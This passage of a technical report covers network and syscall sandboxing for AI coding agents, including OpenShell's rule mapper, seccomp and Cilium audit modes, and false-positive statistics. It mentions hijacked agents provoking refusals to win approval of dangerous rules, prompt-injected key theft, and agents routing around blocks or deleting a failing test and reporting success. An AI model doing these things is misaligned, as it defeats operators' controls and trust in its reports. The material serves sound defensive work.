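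In 2022, StepSecurity released a fix that detects the cache host during each run and adds it to the allowlist automatically. The rule effectively permits the repository's cache, wherever GitHub has put it. This fits better than any fixed host name, but it required code specific to one service. An agent that works on many repositories may have the same problem with storage services for which nobody has written a detector.

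### OpenShell's mechanistic mapper

OpenShell denies a connection unless a rule matches its host, port and program, so it generates rules from refused connections. It calls the component that does this the mechanistic mapper, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. If git tries to reach `github.com` before any rule permits it, the process runs as follows:

1. The proxy refuses the connection and reports it to an aggregator.
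2. The aggregator groups refusals with the same host, port and program. Forty attempts by git produce one group, while an attempt by Python to reach the same host produces another.
3. The mapper turns each group into a draft rule, with a reason and a confidence score.
4. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox. An approved rule takes effect without a restart.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains that the mapper can draft method and path rules when it has sample requests. Otherwise, it drafts a rule for the host and port. The agent can also propose rules, subject to the same approval.

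Request samples are hard to get from a refused connection because the program never sends its request. The original design, in an OpenShell GitHub issue, solved this by first proposing a broad rule that logged requests without blocking them. The mapper would then collect up to 50 samples per group and propose a narrower replacement. If the samples contained only methods that read data, it would propose read-only access, and if they included POST but not DELETE, it would propose read-write access.

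This method-based shortcut would give the coding agent too much access. Git uses POST to clone over HTTPS, even though cloning only reads, so the mapper would propose read-write access, which would also let git push changes. The method and path rules in the current documentation can avoid this because cloning and pushing use different paths.

Generating rules from refused connections can also lead to drafts for destinations the task never needed. An agent that can't reach the usual package index might try a mirror, just as the agent in the bibliography run turned to search engines. The developer would then see draft rules for both the index and the mirror, although the agent would never have tried the mirror if the first connection had worked.

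A hijacked agent could also cause refusals on purpose to get a developer to approve a dangerous destination. The design lists this risk and relies mainly on human approval to counter it. As a further safeguard for internal systems, if an approved name resolves to a private address, OpenShell still blocks the connection until the developer explicitly permits that address.

### From one log to a narrow and a broad rule

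Suppose the coding agent clones the repository `acme/shop` and installs one package. The log is invented, but its requests follow the usual pattern for these tools.

| Program | Destination | Request |
|---|---|---|
| `git-remote-http` | `github.com:443` | `GET /acme/shop/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` |
| `git-remote-http` | `github.com:443` | `POST /acme/shop/git-upload-pack` |
| `python3` | `pypi.org:443` | `GET /simple/flask/` |
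| `python3` | `files.pythonhosted.org:443` | `GET /packages/…/flask-3.1.2.whl` |

The first two lines are the clone. Despite its name, `git-upload-pack` sends data from the server to the agent. In OpenShell's format, a narrow rule for these lines would be:

```yaml
github_clone:
  endpoints:
    - host: github.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
        - allow:
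            method: GET
            path: /acme/shop/info/refs
            query:
              service: git-upload-pack
        - allow:
            method: POST
            path: /acme/shop/git-upload-pack
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/lib/git-core/git-remote-http
```

This rule permits the recorded clone and almost nothing else. If the next task concerns `acme/billing`, the agent can't fetch the code. It also can't clone `acme/shop` if the address ends in `.git`, because that changes the path, even though GitHub treats both addresses as the same repository.

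A broad rule in Harden-Runner's format is much shorter:

```yaml
egress-policy: block
allowed-endpoints: >
  github.com:443
```

Both of those clones would now succeed. The rule would still block a file that a repository fetches from another host, and it would permit much more than the agent needs. Any program in the container could contact GitHub and push data to any repository for which it had a credential.

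The best rule for this agent lies between the two. It would keep git's helper program, the methods and the ends of the paths, but replace `/acme/shop/` with a wildcard. The agent could then clone any repository it had permission to read, but could not push. Someone who knows git could write this rule from a single clone, but a generator would need clones of several repositories to identify which part of the path varies. Even then, the rule would rest on the assumption that the variation is harmless.

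For the package requests, it makes more sense to allow GET requests to any path on the two hosts, since a rule that allows only an exact path would block the next package or even a new version of the same one. The policy has to include both hosts because the installer gets package information from one and the files from the other.

### Data leaving through a permitted destination

Even a policy that lists only necessary hosts can let stolen data out. Kumar (2026), in *Introducing deny list egress policies for Harden-Runner*, describes an attack called Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming, in which malicious code stole credentials, then used the victim's GitHub token to create public repositories and post the credentials there. The data went to `github.com`, which a build job usually has to reach.

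Kumar uses the case to show the limits of blocking only known bad destinations, and recommends an allowlist that attackers can't bypass, along with behaviour-based detection. But an allowlist of hosts and ports would also contain `github.com`, so detection would have to provide most of the protection against this attack.

Method and path rules could be more useful for the coding agent, which only needs to clone repositories. A rule that allows only cloning would block requests to create a repository or push to one. A read-only token would also help, even where no proxy can inspect the traffic, although malicious code might find a more powerful credential elsewhere in the container.

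Package registries pose a similar problem. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, uses the same host for downloads and publishing, so a rule that allows the host permits both. Kumar notes that some attacks spread by using stolen tokens to publish infected packages. An OpenShell rule can limit npm to read-only access, which allows installation but not publishing. The rule also has to be set to enforce, as the GitHub rule is in NVIDIA's sample policy, because in audit mode OpenShell would log the publishing request and let it through.

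Some agents have to write to a public service. NVIDIA's example of a good proposal lets GitHub's command-line tool update files in the `docs/` folder of the OpenShell repository, and nothing else. That repository is public, so a hijacked agent could put a secret in a documentation page, where anyone could read it. OpenShell would allow the request because its rules for ordinary web requests check the method, path and query parameters but not the text of the file.

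## What audit mode records, and what it cannot show

In audit mode, a tool checks each of the agent's actions against a policy and logs the ones the policy doesn't permit, but doesn't block them. If the coding agent's profile omits ptrace, its debugger still works, and the operator can find the logged call and correct the profile before the omission causes a task to fail.

Audit mode checks actions against a policy, whereas the recording that produces a baseline only lists actions. The `audit.json` profile in Kubernetes' tutorial is a recorder despite its name, because it has no list of allowed syscalls and logs every call.

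Audit mode also never makes the agent wait, whereas a tool that asks a person for permission holds the action until someone answers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that can hold actions this way and that treats a request as refused if nobody answers in time.

Vendors sometimes use "audit" to mean enforcement with logging, in which the tool blocks an action and records the block. Docker's *Audit logging* describes a record of every decision to allow or deny, which Docker writes only while an organisation enforces a central policy. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to test sandbox policies in audit mode* (2026) advises operators to watch real denials and add the missing destinations to the running sandbox's policy. That can work well, but the sandbox blocks the agent from each missing destination until an operator adds it.

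### SELinux and AppArmor

Audit mode is older than containers. SELinux's permissive mode and AppArmor's complain mode both log violations but allow them. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that administrators writing a policy for a new application once had to put the whole machine into permissive mode, which removed SELinux's protection from every other program. Permissive domains later let them apply the mode to a single process. SELinux still checks that process, but the kernel logs the accesses it would have denied and allows them.

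A record in Red Hat's issue tracker from October 2025 shows the result. Shortened, it reads:

```
type=AVC … avc: denied { write } for … comm="tlshd" … tclass=dir permissive=1
type=SYSCALL … syscall=access success=yes
```

The word `denied` is misleading here. `permissive=1` means that SELinux only logged the violation, and `success=yes` confirms that the call succeeded. The machine as a whole was in enforcing mode, so only this program's domain was permissive. The program had called `access` to check whether it could write to a directory, and had not yet written anything. Under enforcement the check would have failed, but the log doesn't show whether that would have affected the program.

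ManKier's *audit2allow* describes an early SELinux policy generator that turns logged denials into allow rules, much as OpenShell's mapper does for network connections.

### Seccomp's log action

For each syscall, a seccomp filter returns one of eight actions. If several filters apply to a process, the kernel follows the strictest result. According to Linux man-pages, the order from strictest to mildest is:

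| Action | Effect on the call |
|---|---|
| Kill process | The kernel ends the whole process. |
| Kill thread | The kernel ends the thread that made the call. |
| Trap | The call doesn't run, and the program receives a signal. |
| Error | The call doesn't run, and the program receives an error number set by the filter. |
| Notify | A supervisor process decides. Without one, the call fails. |
| Trace | A program tracing the process through ptrace decides. Without one, the call fails. |
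| Log | The call runs, and the kernel logs it. |
| Allow | The call runs, and the kernel never logs it. |

An operator can turn a generated profile into an audit profile by changing one line. The default action becomes `SCMP_ACT_LOG` instead of `SCMP_ACT_ERRNO`, and the list of allowed calls stays the same. Linux kernel documentation recommends the log action to developers who want to learn which calls an application needs without repeated rounds of testing. For the coding agent's debugger, an entry would look roughly like this:

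```
type=1326 audit(1780300800.120:8841): pid=4127 comm="gdb" exe="/usr/bin/gdb" sig=0 arch=c000003e syscall=101 code=0x7ffc0000
```

Type 1326 marks a seccomp record. `comm` and `exe` identify the program, and the `arch` value stands for 64-bit Intel or AMD, where syscall 101 is `ptrace`. `sig=0` means the kernel sent no signal, and the final code stands for the log action, so the call went ahead. The entry doesn't include the call's arguments, so an entry for `connect` wouldn't show the destination.

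An empty log does not prove that every call was within the profile. The kernel keeps a system-wide list of the actions it may log, and if an administrator has removed `log` from that list, calls outside the profile can run in audit mode without leaving an entry. After the switch to enforcement, the kernel logs calls refused with an error only if logging is turned on for the filter or the Linux audit system is following the process. The Kubernetes tutorial says the log is empty under its enforced profile because the profile allows every necessary call, but the log could also be empty because the kernel wasn't recording refusals.

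Auditing a profile doesn't require giving up all protection, because one profile can combine several actions. In this shortened example, the first group comes from the baseline, and the second contains calls that the baseline lacks but the operator considers plausible:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "syscalls": [
    { "names": ["openat", "read", "write", "connect"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW" },
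    { "names": ["ptrace", "listen", "inotify_init1"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_LOG" }
  ]
}
```

The debugger would work and leave a log entry, and any call outside both groups would fail. But an audit profile can't override a stricter filter, so if another filter on the same process blocks ptrace, the debugger fails even during the audit.

### Cilium's audit mode and Calico's staged policies

Cilium can audit all the traffic it handles on a machine or only the traffic of a single endpoint, which in Kubernetes usually means a pod. An entry for the coding agent would look like this:

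```
agents/coding-agent:54134 (ID:31028) -> 203.0.113.20:443 (world) policy-verdict:none EGRESS AUDITED (TCP Flags: SYN)
```

The agent's pod opened an outgoing connection to port 443 at an outside address. `none` means no rule matched, and `AUDITED` means Cilium let the connection through but would have dropped it under enforcement. Once the operator adds a rule for the address and port, the same connection appears as `L3-L4 ALLOWED`. Under enforcement, a connection that matches no rule appears as `DENIED`.

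Cilium's *Creating Policies from Verdicts* advises against audit mode in production because it suspends every network policy for the traffic it covers, including policies that already worked. Audit mode also handles only rules about addresses and ports, so it can't test a rule about web requests. Audit mode set on a single endpoint lasts only until Cilium restarts, when the endpoint returns to the machine's general setting. If that setting is enforcement, a restart can unintentionally put an unfinished policy into force.

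CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids the restart problem. The operator turns off default denial in the policy itself, for outgoing traffic, incoming traffic or both. Cilium then lets unmatched connections through but logs them as `ALLOWED`, with a separate code for traffic that no rule specifically permitted. A search for `AUDITED` would therefore miss every connection that enforcement would have denied. Turning off default denial has no effect if another policy on the same pod still denies by default.

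Calico, another network plugin for Kubernetes, has a separate type of policy for this purpose, called a staged policy. Calico evaluates it against real traffic without acting on the result. Tigera's *Stage, preview impacts, and enforce policy* explains that the outcome appears in the traffic log's `policies.pending` field. Policies already in force can continue to block traffic, so a staged policy is a better choice than Cilium's audit mode for an agent that already has some restrictions. To enforce the staged policy, the operator creates an ordinary policy with the same rules.

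Tigera's *Dry Run* compares enforced and staged policies on a small application. Enforcing two ordinary policies cut the application off from services it needed, while staging them left it running and logged the connections they would have blocked. Tigera, which develops Calico, promises "complete confidence" from this method, but also warns in its article that a policy can seem to work and then cause problems when an application restarts or scales up. Staging reveals those problems only if the application restarts or scales up while the policy is staged.

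### OpenShell's audit setting

OpenShell's audit setting applies separately to each endpoint and covers only the rules for web requests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists audit as the default. In this mode, the proxy logs a request that breaks the rules and forwards it anyway. OpenShell still refuses connections to unlisted hosts or from unlisted programs. Under the coding agent's narrow GitHub rule, only git's helper could reach GitHub, but in audit mode the helper could push code as well as clone it.

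The default is easy to overlook. The npm rule in NVIDIA's sample policy omits the setting, so OpenShell would only log attempts to break the rule's read-only limit.

If a rule has the setting `enforce` and allows only reading, an attempt to create a repository produces an entry like this:

```
OCSF HTTP:POST [MED] DENIED POST https://api.github.com/user/repos [policy:github_read_only engine:opa]
```

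OCSF is an open standard for security logs. The rest of the line gives the type of request, the severity, the decision, the address and the policy that applied. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* has samples of allowed and denied requests, but none of a violation that audit mode forwarded. Before searching a log for requests that enforcement would have denied, an operator should send one harmless request that the policy forbids and see how OpenShell records it.

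OpenShell has no audit setting for syscalls. Its seccomp filter always blocks ptrace, and users can't change that, so the coding agent's debugger would fail there regardless of the network policy.

In June 2026, russellb's *feat(sandbox): add --permissive flag for audit2allow-style policy discovery* proposed extending audit mode to all outgoing connections except those that OpenShell blocks to protect internal systems. The agent could then finish its task in one run, and the operator could review all the destinations missing from the policy together instead of discovering them one failure at a time. The proposal would keep the seccomp filter but turn off the filesystem restrictions and supply credentials even on connections that the policy would have denied. A maintainer worried that people would start running every sandbox this way and suggested a time limit. russellb liked the idea and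 turned the proposal back into a draft.

### Lost entries, missing tasks and no protection

An audit log is usually much smaller than a full recording because it contains only violations. But if a generated profile lacks a call that programs use to coordinate their threads, a single test run could produce thousands of identical entries. Grouping entries by program and syscall, or by program and destination, makes the log readable.

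Logs can also lose entries. NVIDIA's logging guide warns that OpenShell's file writers can drop events under pressure, and NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* says the same of the channel that sends events out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes log collection as "best-effort". Best-effort logging is a sensible way to keep an agent running, but it means that a log with no violations does not prove that none occurred.

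Jing measured such losses in the log of the system under test. When two processes wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight the loss rose to 31.32%. Locking the file and forcing each record to disk reduced the loss to zero in repeated tests, but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning. The percentages apply only to Jing's implementation, but any operator can run a similar check by making a known number of forbidden requests at once and counting the log entries.

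Even a complete log doesn't show which task caused an entry. The seccomp record includes the program and process ID, and the Cilium record includes the pod. If one container handles twenty tasks in a day, neither record shows whether a debugger was run to investigate a crash or to do something nobody had asked for. The simplest remedy is to run each task in its own container. Otherwise, the operator has to record when each task started and stopped and which processes belonged to it.

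Audit mode does not block the actions it records. If a prompt injection causes the coding agent to send a key to an unlisted server, the theft may be logged accurately, but the attacker still has the key. An operator can limit this risk by auditing a stricter policy while enforcing a more permissive one, as the mixed seccomp profile does, and by giving the agent credentials that would do little harm if stolen.

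### How a real block changes the run

Audit mode shows what an agent does when nothing is blocked, but a real block changes what the model reads and therefore what the agent does next. When OpenShell refuses a connection, the program receives a 403 error with a short explanation. If the policy advisor is on, the error for a refused web request also includes instructions for proposing a new rule and trying again. Under Cilium, a blocked connection may hang until the program times out. An agent could respond differently to these two failures, but neither occurs in audit mode. The kind of error also matters for blocked syscalls, and the operator has to choose it before enforcement.

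An audited run therefore reliably predicts an enforced one only up to the first violation. Suppose the coding agent tries to push code under a policy that allows only cloning. Git first requests a list of what the server already has, then sends the new code. Audit mode logs both steps as violations, but enforcement would stop git at the first. The audit log would also include everything the agent does after a successful push, such as opening a request for review, although those actions might never happen under enforcement.

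This means that the number of would-be denials is a poor measure of harm. The figures in this example are invented:

| Event in one day of audit | Would-be denials | What enforcement might have done |
|---|---|---|
| The debugger inspects a crashed test | 2,400 | The debugger fails at once. The agent adds print statements and finds the fault anyway. |
| A test suite sends usage statistics | 30 | The tests pass without sending them. |
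| The installer fetches a file from an unlisted host | 1 | The installation fails and the task ends. |

The debugger accounts for almost all the entries, but the only lost task comes from the event with a single entry. The guesses in the last column could also be wrong. Without its debugger, the agent might give up, or it might delete the failing test and report success. If the installation failed, the agent might find the file on another server and finish the task, perhaps with a less trustworthy copy.

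Ordinary programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Linux man-pages warn that a seccomp filter can cause bugs when a legitimate operation fails unexpectedly, and that testing may miss these bugs if they are in rarely used code. Audit mode is especially poor at finding them because the call succeeds in audit mode, so the program never runs the code that handles a refusal.

A more useful count is the number of tasks with at least one would-be denial. Suppose 200 tasks ran in audit mode and 12 had one. If the log is complete, enforcing that policy would not have affected the other 188, so it could have broken at most 12 tasks, or 6%. Applying this limit to future tasks requires statistical inference. To find out how many of the 12 would have failed, the operator can rerun them with the policy enforced, in a copy of the environment where a failure does no damage. Each task needs several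 runs, since the agent may respond differently each time.

### Predicted and real denials in Jing's study

Jing's study shows how far predicted blocks can differ from real ones. The system places a policy gate between an agent and a single Windows machine, with the operating system's sandbox as a further barrier. Jing tested the whole arrangement with a behavioural model that predicted what the sandbox would do in each case without running it. The model predicted that 11 of 54 ordinary tasks would fail, a false-denial rate of 20.4%.

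Jing reviewed these 11 cases and found that five only read data. The model had treated them as writes, which the real sandbox would not have done. That left six false denials, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The corrected rate still depends on the model and the review, because Jing did not run every task in the deployed system.

The six remaining denials came from a mismatch between the two layers. The gate allowed the agent to write to its workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writes only in the session's working directory. The gate alone would not have blocked any of the 54 tasks. An operator who audits one layer at a time could miss this kind of block, because a network policy may have no would-be denials for a task that the seccomp profile will stop.

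The model predicted that 7.7% of 117 attacks would succeed, and in a test of the real sandbox 7.6% of 66 did. But in the 94 cases that Jing both modelled and ran, none of the five successes the model predicted was among the five in the test. The two agreed only on the 84 cases where neither had a success. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, and an operator who compares would-be denials with real ones should match them case by case.

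Audit mode avoids some of these errors because it applies the real policy to real actions, so there is no need to guess whether an operation reads or writes. But it can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. In one of Jing's tests, the sandbox refused an operation, and the agent asked for wider permissions without being told to. Nobody was available to approve the request, so it failed. In audit mode, the original operation would have gone ahead, and the agent would have had no reason to ask.

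## Rare legitimate actions and the rate of false positives

Before enforcing a policy, the operator needs to know how many of the would-be denials in the audit log would have mattered, and how often the agent is likely to need to take an action it has not yet taken.

### Deciding what a task needed

A false positive is a denial, or would-be denial, of an action the agent's legitimate task needed. Deciding what the task needed is the difficult part.

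*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tests a supervisor that checks a coding agent's syscalls before they run. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle most of them, and a language model judges the rest. In runs that included an attack, 79% of the false positives came from attempts to open `/etc/passwd`, the file that matches user numbers to names. Commands such as `ls` open it to print the name of each file's owner, and print the number instead if they can't open it. Joos and Pradel count these denials as false positives because the commands were harmless. Under the definition used here, most of them are not false positives, because the agent was fixing a bug and didn't need the names. If a user had asked which colleague owned the files, the same denial would have been a false positive.

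Many command-line tools contact their maker's server at startup to check for a newer version. If the tool carries on without an answer, blocking this check doesn't affect the task. The denial becomes a false positive if the tool waits so long that the task times out, or if the user asked the agent to look for outdated software.

The debugger is a harder case. If enforcement blocks ptrace, the agent might add print statements instead and find the fault an hour later. The task didn't strictly need the debugger, but if only blocks on necessary actions counted as false positives, a policy would look harmless whenever the agent found a way around it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such workarounds in *Permission Denied*. They ran twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, file writes and privileges. They also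 ran one of the agents 100 times under each condition on a task that involved building a compiler. Its success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost of a run was 2.9 times as high with the limits, almost always because the agent rebuilt blocked tools from source or found substitutes.

It makes more sense to treat an action as needed if the task would have failed, cost much more or produced a worse result without it. By that test, the blocked debugger is a false positive. A worse result can be hard to notice. In another of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, agents couldn't install a statistics package in the usual place, so they put it in a private directory. Their calculations were nearly always right, but every test that opened a new session failed because that session couldn't find the package.

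That task also shows how retries inflate the number of denials. In 31 of 36 trials, the proxy refused a request to CRAN, the main R package archive. The agents then tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an operating-system repository that the policy allowed. They needed only the package, not access to every server they tried. Across all tasks, trials that hit the network limit logged an average of 10.5 network denials.

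Like would-be denials, false positives are best counted by task, so the false-positive rate here is the share of legitimate tasks in which the policy denies at least one needed action. Rates per call can look deceptively small. Joos and Pradel's system made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, so if only 0.01% of them had been wrong denials, the average task would have contained nearly three. A rate per task can overstate the harm if it includes denials that didn't matter. In the system's runs without an attack, 3.42% of tool calls included a wrong denial, but only 0.25% failed because of one, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did without supervision.

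### The rule of three

Suppose the coding agent completes 300 tasks in audit mode without a single would-be denial. The true rate may be zero, or the operator may have been lucky. Let *p* be the chance that a task contains at least one would-be denial. If the tasks are independent, the chance that *n* tasks in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

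(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The resulting bound is known as the rule of three. It applies to false positives too, since every false positive in an audit is a would-be denial.

For 300 clean tasks, the bound is 1%. An operator who runs 1,000 tasks a day could turn on enforcement after 300 clean tasks and still break ten tasks a day. The table gives the bound for other numbers of clean tasks and the time an agent doing 20 tasks a day would need to complete them.

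| Clean tasks | Time at 20 tasks a day | Upper bound | Broken tasks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1 week | 2.1% | 21 |
| 300 | 15 days | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 5 months | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 4 years | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A short observation period is likely to miss rare legitimate actions. If one task in 500 needs a debugger, there is a 76% chance that a week of 140 tasks won't include one. The operator would have to watch about 1,500 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

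Only tasks that ran after the policy was complete can count towards *n*. A policy that allows everything in its baseline will produce no violations when the operator checks it against that baseline. If the operator adds a missing host on day ten, the first nine days are no longer an independent test, because they helped shape the policy.

Summaries of the log must also be reliable. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents as GitHub Actions jobs, once had a fault in the code that reads its firewall log. According to GitHub, job summaries reported no blocked requests even when the firewall had blocked some. An operator who trusted those summaries would have counted the affected runs as clean.

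If the record contains would-be denials, the operator needs the full binomial calculation. In the earlier example, 12 of the 200 audited tasks (6%) had at least one would-be denial. The 95% upper bound on the rate for future tasks is just under 10%.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Actions that are individually rare can be common as a group. Suppose there are 50 unusual hosts that the coding agent needs in one task out of 1,000 each. About 5% of tasks then need at least one of them. In a week of 140 tasks, the agent would contact only six or seven of the 50, and a policy generated from that week would still block a needed host in about 4% of later tasks.

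An operator doesn't know how many such hosts remain, but the Good-Turing estimate gives an idea of how often the agent will reach one. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ *N*₁/*N*

This works because a connection whose host appears only once in the record would have been to a new host for someone who had seen all the other connections. Every other connection goes to a host that appears elsewhere in the record. The share of connections whose host appears only once therefore estimates how often a connection goes to a host not seen before.

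If a record of 2,000 connections contains 24 hosts that the agent contacted only once, the next connection has about a 1.2% chance of going to a new host. A task that makes ten connections therefore has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.988^10) of contacting at least one new host.

This calculation treats the ten connections as independent, which they rarely are. In Bühler and colleagues' bibliography task, one step connected to the same service 35 times. If a task contacts an unusual host 35 times, that host no longer counts as seen once, even though no other task has used it, and the estimate comes out too low.

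Counting by task avoids this problem. Suppose the 2,000 connections came from 200 tasks, and that, in addition to the 24 hosts contacted only once, 16 hosts were contacted repeatedly but by only one task each. Forty hosts then appeared in only one task each, an average of 0.2 new hosts per task. If each of those hosts came from a different task, about 20% of future tasks would contact a new host, nearly twice the earlier estimate. The operator can also directly count the tasks that used a host no other task used.

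The method also works for syscalls. In the earlier example of four recorded runs, three made a syscall that no other run made, so the expected share of further runs that need a new syscall is roughly 75%. Four runs are far too few for a precise figure, but the result is a clear sign that the profile is incomplete. Syscall lists usually level off sooner than host lists, because the kernel offers only a few hundred calls, while the number of internet hosts is practically unlimited.

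A new host causes a false positive only if the agent needs it and no wildcard already permits it. The Good-Turing estimate measures how incomplete the record is, so the operator still has to judge how many new hosts would cause false positives.

### Clustered tasks, month-end jobs and drift

Both estimates assume that the observed tasks are independent samples of the agent's future work, but in practice tasks come in clusters. If the 300 clean tasks came from 30 repositories, with ten tasks in each, the later tasks in a repository probably used the same hosts and test suite as the first. The operator has tested closer to 30 cases than 300, and the upper bound for a new repository is about 10%.

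Denials are also concentrated in a few tasks. Five of Davidovich and colleagues' 89 tasks produced half of all blocked actions, while 14 produced none. An average across these tasks describes few of them well, so it's better to estimate a separate rate for each type of task that has enough data.

Some tasks run only on certain dates. Suppose the coding agent builds a software release on the last day of each month, and the build has to contact a signing service. An audit from the 3rd to the 24th would not record that host, however many tasks the agent completed. The rule of three doesn't apply to a job that had no chance of appearing in the sample. The overall false-positive rate could also be misleadingly low, since the release might be the only task that enforcement breaks among thousands that month.

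An agent's actions can change even within a single task. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open-weight models, each with and without reasoning. On software-engineering tasks, the agents mostly read and searched files at first, then turned to editing files and running commands. A recorder that stopped after a fixed number of minutes would miss much of this later activity.

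Drift in an agent's behavior can make the whole record of clean tasks out of date. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma without reasoning used the text-search tool `grep` for 54.7% of its shell commands. Qwen relied more on Python, which accounted for 37% to 39% of its commands. An operator who replaced one model with the other would have to restart the count of clean tasks.

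A change to the policy can also cause false positives, even if the agent stays the same. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes a fix for companies that host their own GitHub server. The compiler that generates each workflow's firewall settings now adds that server's addresses automatically, which ends the "silent blocks after every recompile". Before the fix, an operator could have gone a long time without a false positive and then introduced one by regenerating the file.

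### Why most denials are not attacks

When attacks are rare, even an accurate policy mostly blocks harmless actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is malicious, and the policy blocks 90% of malicious actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. A million actions would divide as follows:

| Type of action | Total | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 denied actions, or 0.9%, are malicious. For at least half of the denied actions to be malicious, the policy could block no more than about one legitimate action in 11,000.

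The policy is still useful because it stops 90 of the 100 malicious actions, but a single denial is very weak evidence of an attack. A reviewer who approved all 10,089 entries in the audit log without reading them would be right 99% of the time, but would also permit every attack the policy had caught.

Published test results can understate the share of blocked calls that are harmless, because attacks are far more common in tests than in ordinary work. Joos and Pradel planted an attack in each of 340 runs and found that 73% of the tool calls their system blocked were malicious. The system blocked 93% of the malicious calls and 3.1% of the harmless ones. If those two rates held but only one call in 10,000 were malicious, only about 0.3% of the blocked calls would be malicious.

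The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Agent-Sentry, a tool that builds a baseline from past runs and looks for unusual sequences of actions. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs finish. With the same error rate on legitimate runs, an operator with 1,000 runs a day would have about 49 legitimate runs stopped daily. If attackers hijacked one run in 1,000, only about 2% of the stopped runs would be hijacked.

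### How varied agents' actions are

Yuan and colleagues' data suggest that coding agents have a long tail of commands. They named the twelve most common shell commands and grouped the rest as "Other", which for Gemma with reasoning made up 50.0% of shell commands on the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 65.5% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. "Other" includes git and pip, which most coding agents use constantly, and entries that the researchers' software couldn't parse. But it also includes the video converter `ffmpeg` and the typesetting program `pdflatex`, which a baseline of ordinary coding tasks might well lack. This variety matters more for network rules that name a program than for seccomp profiles.

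Destinations also vary. Davidovich and colleagues found that the reference solutions for 36 of their 89 tasks needed the network, using 30 different domains in total. They tested the agents under a general allowlist of 205 domains for software developers, which covered only nine of those 30. Yet the network limit alone made only one task impossible. In the others, agents could work around a missing host by getting equivalent files from an allowed one.

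Missing a common action does far more damage than missing a rare one. Joos and Pradel also tested their 60 fixed rules without the language model, refusing anything outside the rules. This stopped every attack but wrongly blocked 45.71% of tool calls, and the share of tasks solved fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly because the agent could no longer write to the repository. These figures don't predict how a generated policy would perform, because the rules were deliberately general and a single recorded task would have shown that the agent needed to write files.

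### GitHub's firewall reports

GitHub has published block rates from its own use of agents. An agentic workflow compiles them, first in the *Daily Firewall Report* (2025) and later in the *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026). Some of the reports cover overlapping periods.

| Date of report | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | 4,164 | 352 | 8.45% |
| 1 January 2026 | 413 | 104 | 25.2% |
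| 13 May 2026 | 665 | 107 | 16.1% |
| 18 May 2026 | 697 | 234 | 34% |
| 21 May 2026 | 1,521 | 488 | 32% |

None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, because nobody labelled the blocked requests by whether the task needed them. The 8.45% includes requests from a news-gathering workflow that the firewall kept from reaching news sites in November, which look like false positives. It also includes forbidden requests that another workflow sent on purpose to test the firewall, which were correctly blocked.

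The figures also do not come from a generated policy in audit mode. GitHub's *Network Permissions* says that each workflow uses a default allowlist or one that its author wrote. Because the firewall enforces the list, an agent can raise the block rate by repeatedly retrying a blocked host.

The denials were also heavily clustered, so the overall rate is a poor guide to a typical workflow on a typical day. All 107 blocks in the report of 13 May came from one of 28 workflows. GitHub recorded no blocks for 17 May and 234 for 18 May, when many tests and agents were running at once.

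The May reports list the destination of every block as "(unknown)", and their explanations differ. The first suggests that an agent was trying to reach OpenAI's servers, and the second attributes the blocks to hosts missing from the allowlist. In the third, GitHub considers failed connections more likely than malicious activity. If the third explanation is right, many of these requests may never have been attempts to reach an outside host.

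In March, GitHub had already found a fault of that kind in one run, where 134 of 212 requests were internal errors of the firewall's proxy that the analysis had counted as blocked traffic. GitHub's *Fix firewall analysis inflating blocked count with internal Squid error entries* (2026) removed such errors from the count on 9 March, two months before the May reports, so the May blocks may have another cause.

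The older reports also have problems. In January, GitHub listed 90 blocks for LinkedIn, 92 for GitHub's own hosts and 36 for package registries. These add up to 218, more than twice the reported total of 104. In the November report, GitHub described its counts for individual domains as estimates. Five days earlier, it had listed blocked hosts such as `data-harvester.io` and `suspicious-api.net`, which look more like invented examples than services an agent would contact.

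Even accurate counts would have to be read alongside the outcome of each task. GitHub (2026) recorded two runs of a moderation workflow in April that made five requests each. In both, the firewall blocked two requests (40%), one to `chatgpt.com` and one to `ab.chatgpt.com`. One run succeeded and the other failed, so the blocks alone can't explain the failure.

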